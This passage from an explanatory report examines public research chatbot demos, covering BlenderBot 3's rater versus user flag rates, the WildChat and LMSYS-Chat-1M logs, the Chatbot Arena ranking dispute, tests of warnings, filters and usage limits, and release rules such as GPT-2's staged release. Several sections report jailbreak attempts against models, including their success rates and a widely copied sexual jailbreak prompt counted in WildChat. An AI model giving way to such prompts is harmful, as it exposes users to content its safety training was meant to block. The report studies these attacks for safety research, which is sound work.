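Paid raters judged about 23,000 messages from the conversations. The team used these judgements, visitors' feedback and some existing safety data to train a reward model, which predicts whether people would call a message good or bad. The reward model then labelled the millions of replies that no person had judged. The team trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. They then had it write new replies, labelled those too, and trained it again. The share of good responses rose to 88.7%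 after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third.

The public supplied realistic conversations, but most of the useful judgement came from paid raters. In experiments on a smaller version of the model, Xu and colleagues found that training directly on visitors' thumbs up and thumbs down brought no significant gain, and that training the chatbot to imitate the visitors made it worse. A reward model trained on about 94,000 of the visitors' reactions predicted the paid raters' judgements correctly 80.7% of the time, while one trained on about 23,000 paid judgements was correct 88.8% of the time. Combining the two, after removing feedback from unreliable visitors, raised this only to 89.2%.

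The realism seems to have mattered. Adding existing public dialogue data to the training brought no gain. On a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed unsafe messages and false alarms, the demo's safety classifier scored between 80 and 94 on older test sets, most of which came from paid workers, but only 51 on the demo's own conversations. After the team retrained it with examples from the demo, it scored 98. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the old classifier had already blocked the unsafe replies it could recognise, leaving only the ones it had missed in the data.

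The headline result, 94.4% against 85.3%, comes from 213 conversations that the team selected because they were safe up to that point, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles provocation. Xu and colleagues also tested the new model with the public. Over 957 conversations, visitors liked 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for the old one, and disliked 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. They called the new model's replies nonsensical slightly more often.

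### How often was BlenderBot 3 inappropriate?

Joelle Pineau's figure of 0.11%, in the announcement by Shuster and colleagues, counted only the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. The paid raters found many more. They judged 0.6% of the bot's messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones, meaning conversations in which the demo's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. According to Xu and colleagues, about 70% of participants had standard conversations and 30% adversarial ones, which gives an average of:

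0.70 × 0.6% + 0.30 × 2.4% = 1.14%

This is about ten times the rate Pineau reported. The comparison looks unfair at first because her figure covers the first few days, while the raters' sample runs from August to November 2022. The average also counts participants when it should count messages, since someone who chats for hours receives more replies than someone who leaves after two replies.

Neither problem explains the gap. Xu and colleagues also report that users flagged 0.10% of messages between August and November, almost the same rate as in the first days. By their counts, 29% of the bot's replies came in adversarial conversations, so weighting by messages still gives about 1.1%.

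| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bot's messages | 71% | 29% | 100% |
| Users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% | 0.10% |
| Paid raters judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Raters' rate divided by users' rate | 6 | 23 | 11 |

Most of the gap exists because visitors rarely give feedback. They left no reaction to over 95% of the bot's messages, and the 0.10% figure counts all of those as acceptable. Among the messages that did get a reaction, visitors called 2.3% inappropriate, twice the raters' rate. That rate is skewed too, because people presumably react most often to replies they find unusually good or bad.

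The figures also suggest that people who provoked the bot were less likely to flag its inappropriate replies. The raters found such replies four times as often in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, but users flagged replies at nearly the same rate in both.

Of the messages that users flagged as inappropriate, paid raters judged 46% to be good. The bot wrote about 2.76 million messages in this period, so a rate of 1.1% implies that about 30,000 were inappropriate. Users flagged about 2,800, and the raters would have found fault with about 1,500 of those. By this rough estimate, users' flags caught at most one in twenty of the messages that the raters would have called inappropriate.

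Paid raters can be wrong too, and Xu and colleagues found that they often disagreed with users about every kind of complaint. But the raters judged a sample of messages whether or not anyone had complained, so their figure of 1.1% is a much better estimate than Pineau's 0.1%, which was probably much too low. The bot wrote about 12 messages per conversation, so a rate of 0.1% means an inappropriate message in about one conversation in 80, while 1.1% could mean as many as one in eight.

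### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Two other teams ran free public chatbots largely to collect conversations for other researchers. Zhao and colleagues gathered WildChat between April 2023 and May 2024 through two chatbots on Hugging Face, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Visitors needed no account. The published collection has 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages, from about 205,000 IP addresses. About half of the messages are in English, and the largest groups of users were in the United States, Russia and China.

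*LMSYS-Chat-1M* contains a million conversations with 25 models, from about 210,000 IP addresses. The team behind Chatbot Arena collected them on its website between April and August 2023. Nearly half are with Vicuna-13B, because the site offered it by default.

The LMSYS team tried four uses for the data. It turned a small open model into a content moderator that did about as well as GPT-4 on 110 difficult messages. It trained a chatbot on 45,000 of the conversations, and the chatbot came close to the quality of Vicuna with less than a tenth of the training text. It picked out 200 hard questions for comparing models. It also used 50 attempts at jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, to compare how well models resist. The attempts succeeded 16% of the time against Llama 2 and 74% of the time against Alpaca.

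Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on WildChat. It scored slightly higher on a standard test than other open models of its size, but well below GPT-3.5. They could also use the data to observe a company's changes from outside. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's messages were toxic more often than the users', but the rate dropped sharply after OpenAI updated its models in late June.

Wealthy companies have far more conversations but rarely release them, so academics often have access only to public collections. These are also easy to reuse. The LMSYS team points out that researchers can give the same questions to other models and collect new answers, which exposes no new visitors to the models.

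The visitors' privacy is harder to protect. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many identifying details their software found or missed. The LMSYS team tried to remove whole conversations that contained such details. Such software looks for names and numbers, but a person's account of their divorce, employer and illness might identify them without either. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah and colleagues studied the personal things people disclose in these conversations.

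Researchers have also linked conversations by the same user, which Zhao and colleagues had said might be possible. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used WildChat's scrambled internet addresses to track how people's habits changed over time. The method is imprecise, since several people can share an address. Their purpose was harmless, but others could use the same method to cause harm.

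### Who visits demos?

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat-4.8M, a newer and larger version of the collection with conversations up to July 2025, with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Travel was five times as common on Copilot. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

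Part of this difference must come from Copilot, which people reach through a search engine and often use to look up facts. Its users aren't a neutral sample of the public either. But the direction of the difference is unsurprising, because Zhao and colleagues had warned that most of their visitors probably worked with computers, since they found the chatbot on a site for AI developers or through links on Reddit.

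Public collections of chat logs also differ in content. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring these logs, reports that WildChat contains more creative writing than LMSYS-Chat-1M. It also reports a cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Some visitors submit messages in bulk instead of chatting, presumably because the computing is free. The LMSYS team found groups of nearly identical messages that someone had probably submitted with a script. WildChat had the same problem on a larger scale. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in its later data, caused by repeated templates for tasks such as translation, and left out everything from September 2024 onwards.

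#### Attacks and publicity

Deliberate attacks distort the record further. At least one of two toxicity detectors flagged 10.5% of users' messages in WildChat, and most of the toxic messages were sexual. The researchers think anonymity may have attracted people who wanted such content. Many attacks were exact copies of prompts circulating online. One prompt, Narotica, appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 internet addresses. The number of attacks in a log therefore depends heavily on which prompts are popular and how persistent a few people are.

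Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied the 777,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They found 6,403 apparent jailbreak attempts, but many were repeats, and only 2,199 of the texts were distinct. Two automatic methods together flagged 3% of users' messages as hostile or coercive towards the model. After checking samples, mostly with an AI judge, the researchers estimated the true rate at 0.9%. In much of what one method flagged, people were asking the model for toxic text rather than abusing it.

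The researchers also found that some models received 13 times as much harassment as others. The largest differences appeared in users' first messages, before the models had written anything, so replies in those conversations can't have caused them. Across models, the harassment rate ranged from 0.2% to 7% in first messages, but only from 0.3% to 2.3% in later ones. The models probably attracted different visitors, or people adjusted their opening messages to what they expected each model to tolerate, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

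Press coverage can quickly change a demo's audience. Before launching BlenderBot 3, Meta ran a small trial with people recruited through advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that these people attacked the bot much less than later users did. They also talked less about divisive politics and Meta itself, which were the subject of many conversations after the launch and the news stories. The researchers don't give figures, and the two groups may have differed in other ways too. Still, data from a demo's first weeks may partly reflect how people reacted to the news about it.

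Researchers can correct for some of this by removing the attacks. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, excludes WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before sampling 100,000. That is sensible for studying ordinary conversations that go wrong, but a study of how a model behaves under attack would need the conversations this method removes.

### Who learns from Chatbot Arena's votes?

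Visitors to Chatbot Arena contribute votes as well as conversations, and developers and the press treat the resulting ranking of models as a leading measure of quality. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models, and argued that the ranking favoured a few large companies.

The first complaint was that companies could privately test unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how visitors voted, and release only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores can inflate the result even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each get a score that is typically off by ten points in either direction, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

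Singh and colleagues' second complaint was that the site's data was shared unevenly. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. This matters because developers can train on what visitors ask. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

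Arena, as the organisers now call themselves, disputed much of this. They replied that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. By their analysis, testing 50 versions raises a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new visitors vote. They also objected that the test in the training experiment uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't measure how people on the site would vote. That is fair, but the experiment still suggests that the data help a model answer the kind of questions Arena's visitors ask.

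One of the disputes is mostly about definitions. Arena accused Singh and colleagues of giving open models only 8.8% of the total when the real figure was 40.9%. But the 8.9% that Singh and colleagues reported covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Several of the critics had a stake in the results because they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began the study because they thought one of the company's models was appearing too rarely. They disclosed this, and some of their co-authors came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI.

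Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. It didn't promise to publish the scores of versions that developers withdrew. Willison found these unpublished scores the most interesting point in the paper and was disappointed that Arena's first reply didn't address them. He argued that hiding the scores encourages companies to game the ranking and deprives everyone else of useful information about how well they are doing. The visitors who voted on Meta's 27 versions were unpaid, and most of what Meta learned from their votes stayed private.

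### Could researchers learn the same with less exposure?

Paid testers can replace the public for some purposes. They were better judges of BlenderBot 3's replies than its visitors were, and they can attack a model deliberately. Since many public attacks are copied from prompts that anyone can find online, a team can collect those prompts and try them before launch. Paid testers are a poor substitute when researchers want to know what people would choose to ask. They also have to read offensive material, but a few hundred people who know what the job involves are easier to protect than an unlimited number of strangers.

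A team can preserve more of that freedom with a closed panel, inviting a limited number of people to use the system as they like. Meta's small trial before the launch was close to this. It would have represented friendly conversation reasonably well, but not what happened after the press arrived. A team could combine a panel with paid attackers, though it would still have to guess how common attacks would be in public.

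Companies can also study people who already use their products. Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Copilot exposed nobody to an untested system. Microsoft's internal reviewers approved the work, software removed identifying details, and every published figure combined data from more than 200 users. The study also represented ordinary people better than WildChat does. But outsiders can't check the results, because Microsoft can't release the conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson partly made up for this by repeating their analysis on WildChat and publishing the code.

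Conversations are hard to interpret even when researchers have millions of them, so interpretations need checking. Hicke and Tomlinson used a language model to decide whether users had completed their tasks. In a test sample, two people agreed with each other only 62% of the time, and the model agreed with them even less. Researchers also can't learn from studies of existing products how people will use something that doesn't exist yet, which is often what the makers of a prototype want to know.

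Replaying old conversations is the cheapest alternative and the safest for the public. A team can test a new model on thousands of real questions from WildChat before anyone else sees it. But the team won't learn how people would respond to the new answers, and the questions go out of date. Requests to generate text rose from 23% of WildChat conversations to 55% in about a year and a half.

The rarer a failure is, the more conversations a team needs to see it. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens in one conversation in 100, a team needs about 300 conversations, which a closed panel could easily supply. For a failure that happens in one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. Only a fairly popular demo will produce that many, so the scientific case for opening a prototype to everyone is strongest when the team is looking for rare failures. But someone then has to find the failure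 among 30,000 conversations, and BlenderBot 3's visitors flagged very few of the bad replies they received.

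## Do warnings, filters and access limits work?

A team that opens its prototype to everyone can still limit the harm. Visitors may meet these safeguards, roughly in this order: a waiting list or age check, a warning with terms to accept, filters on what they type and on the answers, a usage limit, and a button for reporting bad answers. As a last resort, the team can close the demo. Researchers have tested warnings in randomised experiments, and Meta published figures on BlenderBot 3's filters and report button. Waiting lists, age checks and usage limits are also common, but the case for them rests mostly on reasoning and a few incidents.

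### Waiting lists and age checks

A waiting list keeps the audience small enough for the team to watch and lets the team fix faults before admitting more people, but it doesn't keep out people who behave badly. Shuster and colleagues report that even in Meta's relatively friendly trial of BlenderBot 3 before the launch, paid raters judged 31% of users' messages bad. They judged 42% of those bad messages, or about one in eight of all messages, rude or inappropriate.

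Meta limited BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, but visitors went straight from a cover page and terms to the chat, so the limit seems to have depended on their honesty. Asking for identity documents would keep children out more reliably, but a research team would then hold far more sensitive data than its demo needs.

### Delphi's warnings

Three days after Delphi's launch, *Ask Delphi* (Downes, 2021) quoted its makers' description of it as "a computational model for descriptive ethics". The description was accurate, but only visitors who already knew the difference between descriptive and normative ethics would have understood it as a limit. Delphi's answers were much plainer, such as "Delphi says: you should".

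After the first disclaimer, the Delphi page added three boxes for users to tick. According to Carnegie Council, the terms acknowledged that Delphi could still make offensive statements. By late November, the page said that Delphi "speculates" rather than "says" and called it a research prototype, as Metz (2021) reported in *Can a machine learn morality?*. A notice added that "model outputs should not be used for advice for humans".

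Nobody seems to have measured what these changes did. The team was also updating the model and its filters, so a fall in complaints wouldn't have shown that the warnings worked.

Many people still took Delphi for a moral authority, and GeekWire blamed the way the institute had presented it. It had the name of an oracle, and the page only returned verdicts on whatever visitors described. A notice against using the verdicts as advice contradicted the page's only function. Many visitors had also first heard about Delphi elsewhere. In early November, after the first disclaimer, Dawson half-jokingly invited readers with a dilemma to get "life advice" from it. AI2 added to the confusion in December, when it described Delphi in its newsletter as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes".

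Press coverage may exaggerate how many people were confused, since many visitors came only to make Delphi fail. But a warning on the page could not help people who saw a verdict shared without it.

### Do disclaimers change what people do?

Three experiments tested general warnings like those chatbots now carry. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The students chose one, read an argument for the other that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their minds. Only some students saw ChatGPT's standard warning with the argument.

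In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had American adults read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. One group of about 100 saw a standard warning after the article.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment with 400 paid online workers. They answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. Much of the advice was deliberately bad. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information.

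| Experiment | Outcome | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | Students switched to the AI's diagnosis | 15.9% with the warning, 15.3% without; odds ratio 1.09 (95% interval 0.46 to 2.59) |
| Spearing and colleagues | General trust in AI-generated information | Partial eta squared 0.004, not significant |
| Spearing and colleagues | Agreement with the article's claims | Partial eta squared below 0.001, not significant |
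| *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | Rate of following good advice divided by rate of following bad, logic questions | 1.62 with the warning, 1.17 without (p = 0.04) |
| *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | The same ratio, estimation questions | 1.38 with the warning, 1.32 without (p = 0.4) |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the warning made no difference. The medical trial's interval is so wide that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of switching. The students also already distrusted the advice, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce.

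The result on the misleading article is stronger evidence that a general warning has little effect. Reading the article instead of an unrelated one accounted for roughly 3.4% of the variation in people's agreement scores, and adding the warning accounted for less than 0.1% (both figures are partial eta squared). The researchers calculated that the data were almost six times as likely if the warning had no effect on agreement as if it had one.

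On the logic questions, people given the reminder rejected bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% without it, and didn't become more suspicious of good advice. This is encouraging, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. The experiment also compared three interventions on two tasks, so one result with a p-value just under the usual threshold for significance is modest evidence.

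Two smaller studies are harder to interpret. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about medical chatbot answers. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, but the researchers didn't randomise the scenarios. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) reports that some of 52 respondents took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. But people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so the ratings can't be a very good measure of influence.

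More specific information seems to work better. In a second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, with 620 people, a short correction that called the article misleading and criticized the theory reduced agreement with its claims (d = 0.36, a fairly small effect). Demo teams can't write such corrections in advance because they don't know which answers will be wrong, but they often know what kinds of mistake their model makes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the evidence and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail had helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. By this reasoning, Delphi's page should have said that rewording a question could reverse the verdict.

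Links to sources may also help in demos that answer factual questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that among 308 people, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

None of these experiments tested a "research prototype" label or checkboxes, so the label's effect remains unknown. A warning can still be worth including as part of asking for consent, or because it may help the developer in court.

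### The rest of the page

Visitors also judge a chatbot by its appearance. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, studied this at Meta with 40 people in the United States. In a 90-minute remote session, each participant chatted with a research chatbot for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire and was interviewed. The page showed system messages separately from the bot's replies, for example to explain that a safety filter had stopped the conversation. Half of the participants also saw a simple abstract face representing the bot.

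People who saw the face rated the bot's emotional awareness at 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for people who didn't. They also found it more engaging (3.8 against 3.2, p = 0.05). With 20 people in each group and 13 ratings to compare, only the difference in emotional awareness is convincing. In the interviews, most participants didn't think the face had affected them.

A team can therefore weaken its own warning by decorating the page. Someone who has just read that the bot is an unreliable prototype may still think it understands their feelings because of a drawing they barely noticed. Participants liked the system's explanations, but every participant saw them, so the study can't show whether they made anyone more careful.

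### Filters

BlenderBot 3's input and output filters used the same safety classifier, which Meta trained on toxic Wikipedia comments, adversarial conversations with chatbots and other examples. Meta had trained the previous version, BlenderBot 2, to be safe by itself. Shuster and colleagues switched to a separate classifier because their tests suggested that it was safer and kept the bot engaging. They also trained the model to recover gracefully after saying something offensive.

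In tests without the filters, at least one of three automatic tools flagged 1.1% of the model's replies to harmless messages as unsafe, and 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages written to provoke it. With the filters on, paid raters judged about 1.1% of the public demo's replies inappropriate. The messages and judges were different, so subtracting one figure from another wouldn't measure the filters' effect. Meta's figures show how much got past the filters but not how much the filters stopped. A team could find that out by keeping the blocked replies and having people judge a sample.

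Filters also go out of date quickly. Meta had to retrain BlenderBot 3's filters with examples from the demo, and the Delphi team fixed its filters as visitors found failures. Carnegie Council noted that Delphi's first version condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children, and that version 1.0.4 no longer did but still gave other laughable verdicts. Correcting the examples people have shared online is weak evidence of how a system will handle inputs nobody has tried yet.

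Stricter filters would catch more, but they also block harmless questions, as Galactica's apparently did with questions about queer theory and AIDS. This most hurts people with serious questions about sensitive subjects.

### Usage limits

Teams limit use mainly to control costs and stop people from submitting messages in bulk. One sexual prompt, Narotica, appeared 3,903 times in the WildChat collection but came from only 211 IP addresses. Letting each address send it only five times would have stopped at least 2,848 of those messages, or 73%, assuming that nobody switched addresses. Determined people do switch, so a limit on each visitor works best against people who won't make that effort.

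A limit on a demo's total use is harder to get around. Delphi received about 140,000 questions a day, which at an error rate of 20% means 28,000 disputed answers. A limit of 5,000 questions a day would have reduced that to about 1,000. Downes found that Delphi failed several times from overload, which also limited its use, but a team can set a planned limit to match what it can monitor.

The main drawback of access limits is that they obstruct outsiders who want to test a model properly. At 50 questions a day, someone would need more than five months to repeat the Delphi team's test of about 8,000 statements. A team can solve this by giving known researchers a higher limit.

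### Report buttons

A report button can help later visitors if the team reads the reports and acts on them, but the person who presses it has already read the answer. BlenderBot 3's visitors flagged very few of its inappropriate replies, and Behrooz and colleagues suggest that one reason is that people get absorbed in the chat. One participant told them, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it", and said they wouldn't evaluate it until afterwards. More absorbing demos may therefore get fewer reports. People who saw the abstract face said they were somewhat more willing to give feedback (4.1 against 3.6), but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.19), and the study measured what people said they would do, not how often they pressed the button.

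Some reports are also malicious. Shuster and colleagues describe a test in which half of the users were trolls who gave unsafe or misleading examples. A system trained on everyone's examples made errors 31% of the time, compared with 4% when all the users were helpful. Discarding suspicious examples, along with those from users who seemed untrustworthy overall, reduced the rate to 12%. A team can only judge users this way if it can tell which reports came from the same person, which is difficult when visitors are anonymous.

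### Closing the demo

Closing a demo's page ends all new use of the model if the team has kept the weights private. Microsoft ended new use of Tay, although screenshots of its posts survived. If the weights are public, closing the page removes only the easiest way to use the model.

If Meta had closed BlenderBot 3's chat page after the first weekend, people could still have run the two smaller versions without the filters, which were separate from the model. In tests without filters, automatic tools flagged 5% of the smallest version's replies to harmless messages and 29% of its replies to ordinary unsafe ones.

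As with Galactica, closing the demo page still protects most casual visitors, but people who keep using the model will no longer see the team's warnings. Releasing weights on request is a compromise, because the team knows who has them and can ask those people to stop.

A team can close a demo page and reopen it later, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. It would therefore be sensible to run the demo for a while first and use what visitors find to decide whether to publish the weights at all.

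### What can a small team afford?

A warning takes almost no effort to write, which probably helps explain why it is the most familiar safeguard. Filters are more expensive because a second model has to check every message and reply. A university group can use a company's filter, as the Alpaca team did, but it then depends on that company's judgment of what is harmful and sends visitors' messages to the company.

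The main burden is often people's time. Suppose one researcher reads 1% of a demo's answers and spends ten seconds on each. At Delphi's 140,000 questions a day, this would take nearly four hours a day. With a daily limit of 5,000, it would take less than ten minutes. For a small team, a daily limit is probably the best safeguard to start with, because it makes the others manageable.

Testing a warning is also fairly cheap. The 400 workers in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* earned about $540 in total, excluding any fees paid to the recruitment site. Interviews cost more. Behrooz and colleagues paid their 40 participants $4,000 in total. A demo team could also show consenting visitors one of two warnings at random and compare how many in each group then ask for personal advice.

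## What rules have been proposed for academic releases?

Since 2019, companies, universities and research bodies have proposed several sets of rules for releasing research models. Nearly all are voluntary. Most concern papers, code and weights, and some of the best-known don't cover web demos at all, so anyone planning a public demo has to work out which parts apply.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. It had trained four sizes of the model but published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It then released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November (Solaiman, Brundage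 and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

OpenAI used the delay to study the models. Four research organisations tested the larger versions, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports average scores out of 10 of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI saw the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to release the largest model. But a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda, including for white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI also monitored online forums, where it found people discussing misuse but nobody building the tools for it.

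It is hard to tell from this whether staged release worked. The delay may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't see everything skilled groups were doing. In August it had said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model or findings from its partners might change its plans, but it didn't specify what would be bad enough to stop the next release.

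Holding a model back also achieves little if others publish a similar one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, more than five groups had told the company by August that they had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. By the time OpenAI released its largest version, other developers had released bigger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

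Some teams followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their model GROVER. AI21 Labs applied the same idea to a demo, running it on a model no bigger than those already public. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted page before publishing the weights, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

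OpenAI's schedule controlled when the weights were released but not what other people built with them. In May 2019 Adam King opened TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could try the released models in a browser. The site may have widened access more than the release of the next larger model did.

### Why researchers resisted

Shevlane's interviews from 2019 to 2021 help explain why staged release did not become normal practice. He studied the conference ethics rules, GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API. In his account, people who wanted to restrict access to research for safety reasons met resistance from other researchers and the institutions they were trying to change.

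AI researchers normally publish their code promptly so that others can check and build on their results. Once a paper is out, its authors can demand a citation but can't stop anyone from using their ideas. Papers at major conferences also bring researchers jobs and promotions. Researchers who follow a rule to wait therefore give up something they value, and a rival who ignores the rule may publish first.

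An API or hosted demo changes this because the developer keeps the weights and can monitor users or cut them off. But this control also limits research, because outside researchers can do less with a model they can only query. Shevlane aimed to describe and explain these practices, not to recommend one, and his interviews ended before ChatGPT made hosted models familiar to the public.

### Review before publication

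Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) tries to make researchers think about harm before a finished model is ready to release. It has six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Individual researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and should discuss those consequences with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review possible harms while a project is still taking shape, and commend people who point them out.
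- Conferences and journals should ask reviewers whether the authors have thought seriously about consequences, and should set up a separate process for judging risky papers.

The proposal has two kinds of conference review because authors who expect to be rejected for admitting risks have an incentive to hide them. Ordinary reviewers would judge only how carefully the authors had considered the risks. A separate group with wider expertise would judge the risks themselves and could suggest removing details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. Partnership on AI wants the effort to match the size of the contribution, so a small improvement might need only a sentence citing earlier discussions.

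Conferences had already begun doing some of this. Besides asking for impact statements, NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 and announced a checklist for authors shortly before the recommendations came out. Because these practices came first, they can't count as adoption of the Partnership's advice, though its consultations may have influenced them. Solaiman and colleagues had reported in 2019 that some partner organisations were trying out early versions of the Partnership's process, including the software company Salesforce when deciding to publish its language model CTRL.

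Partnership on AI's recommendations offer little direct help with a public demo. The group acknowledged that in AI there is often "no clear line" between spreading research and deploying a product, but it focused on publication and left rules for deployment to later work. A team that follows all its advice to researchers will probably have thought about what could go wrong with a demo, but it still won't know how many people to give access to or when to take the demo offline.

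### Stanford's review board

In May 2022 Liang and colleagues proposed a board to help developers decide which outside researchers should get access to their models. They thought it was a mistake for each developer to set its own policy, because one careless release could harm everyone and because developers would keep rediscovering the same problems. They divided a release decision into four questions:

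- What should the developer release? It could give access to the model itself, through an API or by sharing the weights, or publish the means to build one, such as the code and training data.
- To whom? Access would start with trusted colleagues and widen in stages.
- When? Each stage should begin only once the model meets set conditions.
- How? The developer should maintain the release as it would maintain software, take reports of faults and tell users about changes.

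The board would handle requests in five steps:

1. The developer announces which models are available and what research it thinks is most needed.
2. A researcher sends a proposal of two or three pages, explaining the aim, the access required and how to manage the risks.
3. At least three reviewers, including the developer, assess the proposal, and the board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring it.
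4. The developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would be able to see that it had. Liang and colleagues expected the reviewers' discussion to change some developers' minds. Letting the developer make the final decision is an obvious weakness, but companies might well have refused to join a board that could order them to share a model.

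*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral "staged release board" or government auditors help decide who gets early access to a model. Researchers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access.

The board would not have reviewed public demos, because Liang and colleagues excluded user testing, citing Google's AI Test Kitchen as an example. A professor who wanted to study a chatbot's biases would submit a plan to the board, but the chatbot's developer could open it to millions of people without consulting the board. Their four questions are still useful for demos. A team could answer them in an afternoon, and the Delphi and Galactica teams most needed to consider "to whom?"

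Nobody seems to have created the proposed board. Stanford CRFM, the centre that published the proposal, doesn't mention one when it describes its work. Stanford HAI reports that CRFM appointed an advisory board for its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, but that board has no role in release decisions.

The problem the review board was meant to solve persisted. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that the companies still acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They recommended, among other measures, that policymakers create an access programme run by an independent intermediary, similar to what Stanford had proposed two years earlier.

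### The Partnership on AI's later guidance

Partnership on AI released its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023, with "research release" as one of its release types. It took public comments until January 2024 and published a revision that November, which extended the advice beyond organisations that train models to those that adapt them, host them or build applications on them. This change makes sense for demos, since a university group often adapts someone else's model and runs it on another company's site.

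The Partnership on AI's 2024 revision came with three detailed checklists, for frontier models with restricted access, general-purpose models with open release, and frontier models that stay inside a company. None is for research releases, but the revision kept them as a category, and the Partnership on AI website still generates advice for them. The project's page lists no publication later than November 2024.

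Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, published with the revision, defends lighter rules for research. It argues that a release demonstrating a new technique doesn't need the same safeguards as a large deployment that could affect millions of people. This is reasonable when a release is only one or the other, but Delphi was both a demonstration of a new technique and a large deployment that answered four million questions.

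An academic team could plausibly class the same model as either an advanced model or a research release, and the choice matters even more if the team also publishes the model's weights. The minimum for an open release of an advanced model, such as a chatbot, includes a licence that forbids harmful uses, tests by outside researchers and a way to report incidents. For a research release, the licence is only recommended, and the minimum doesn't include outside tests or incident reporting.

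### What researchers think of review

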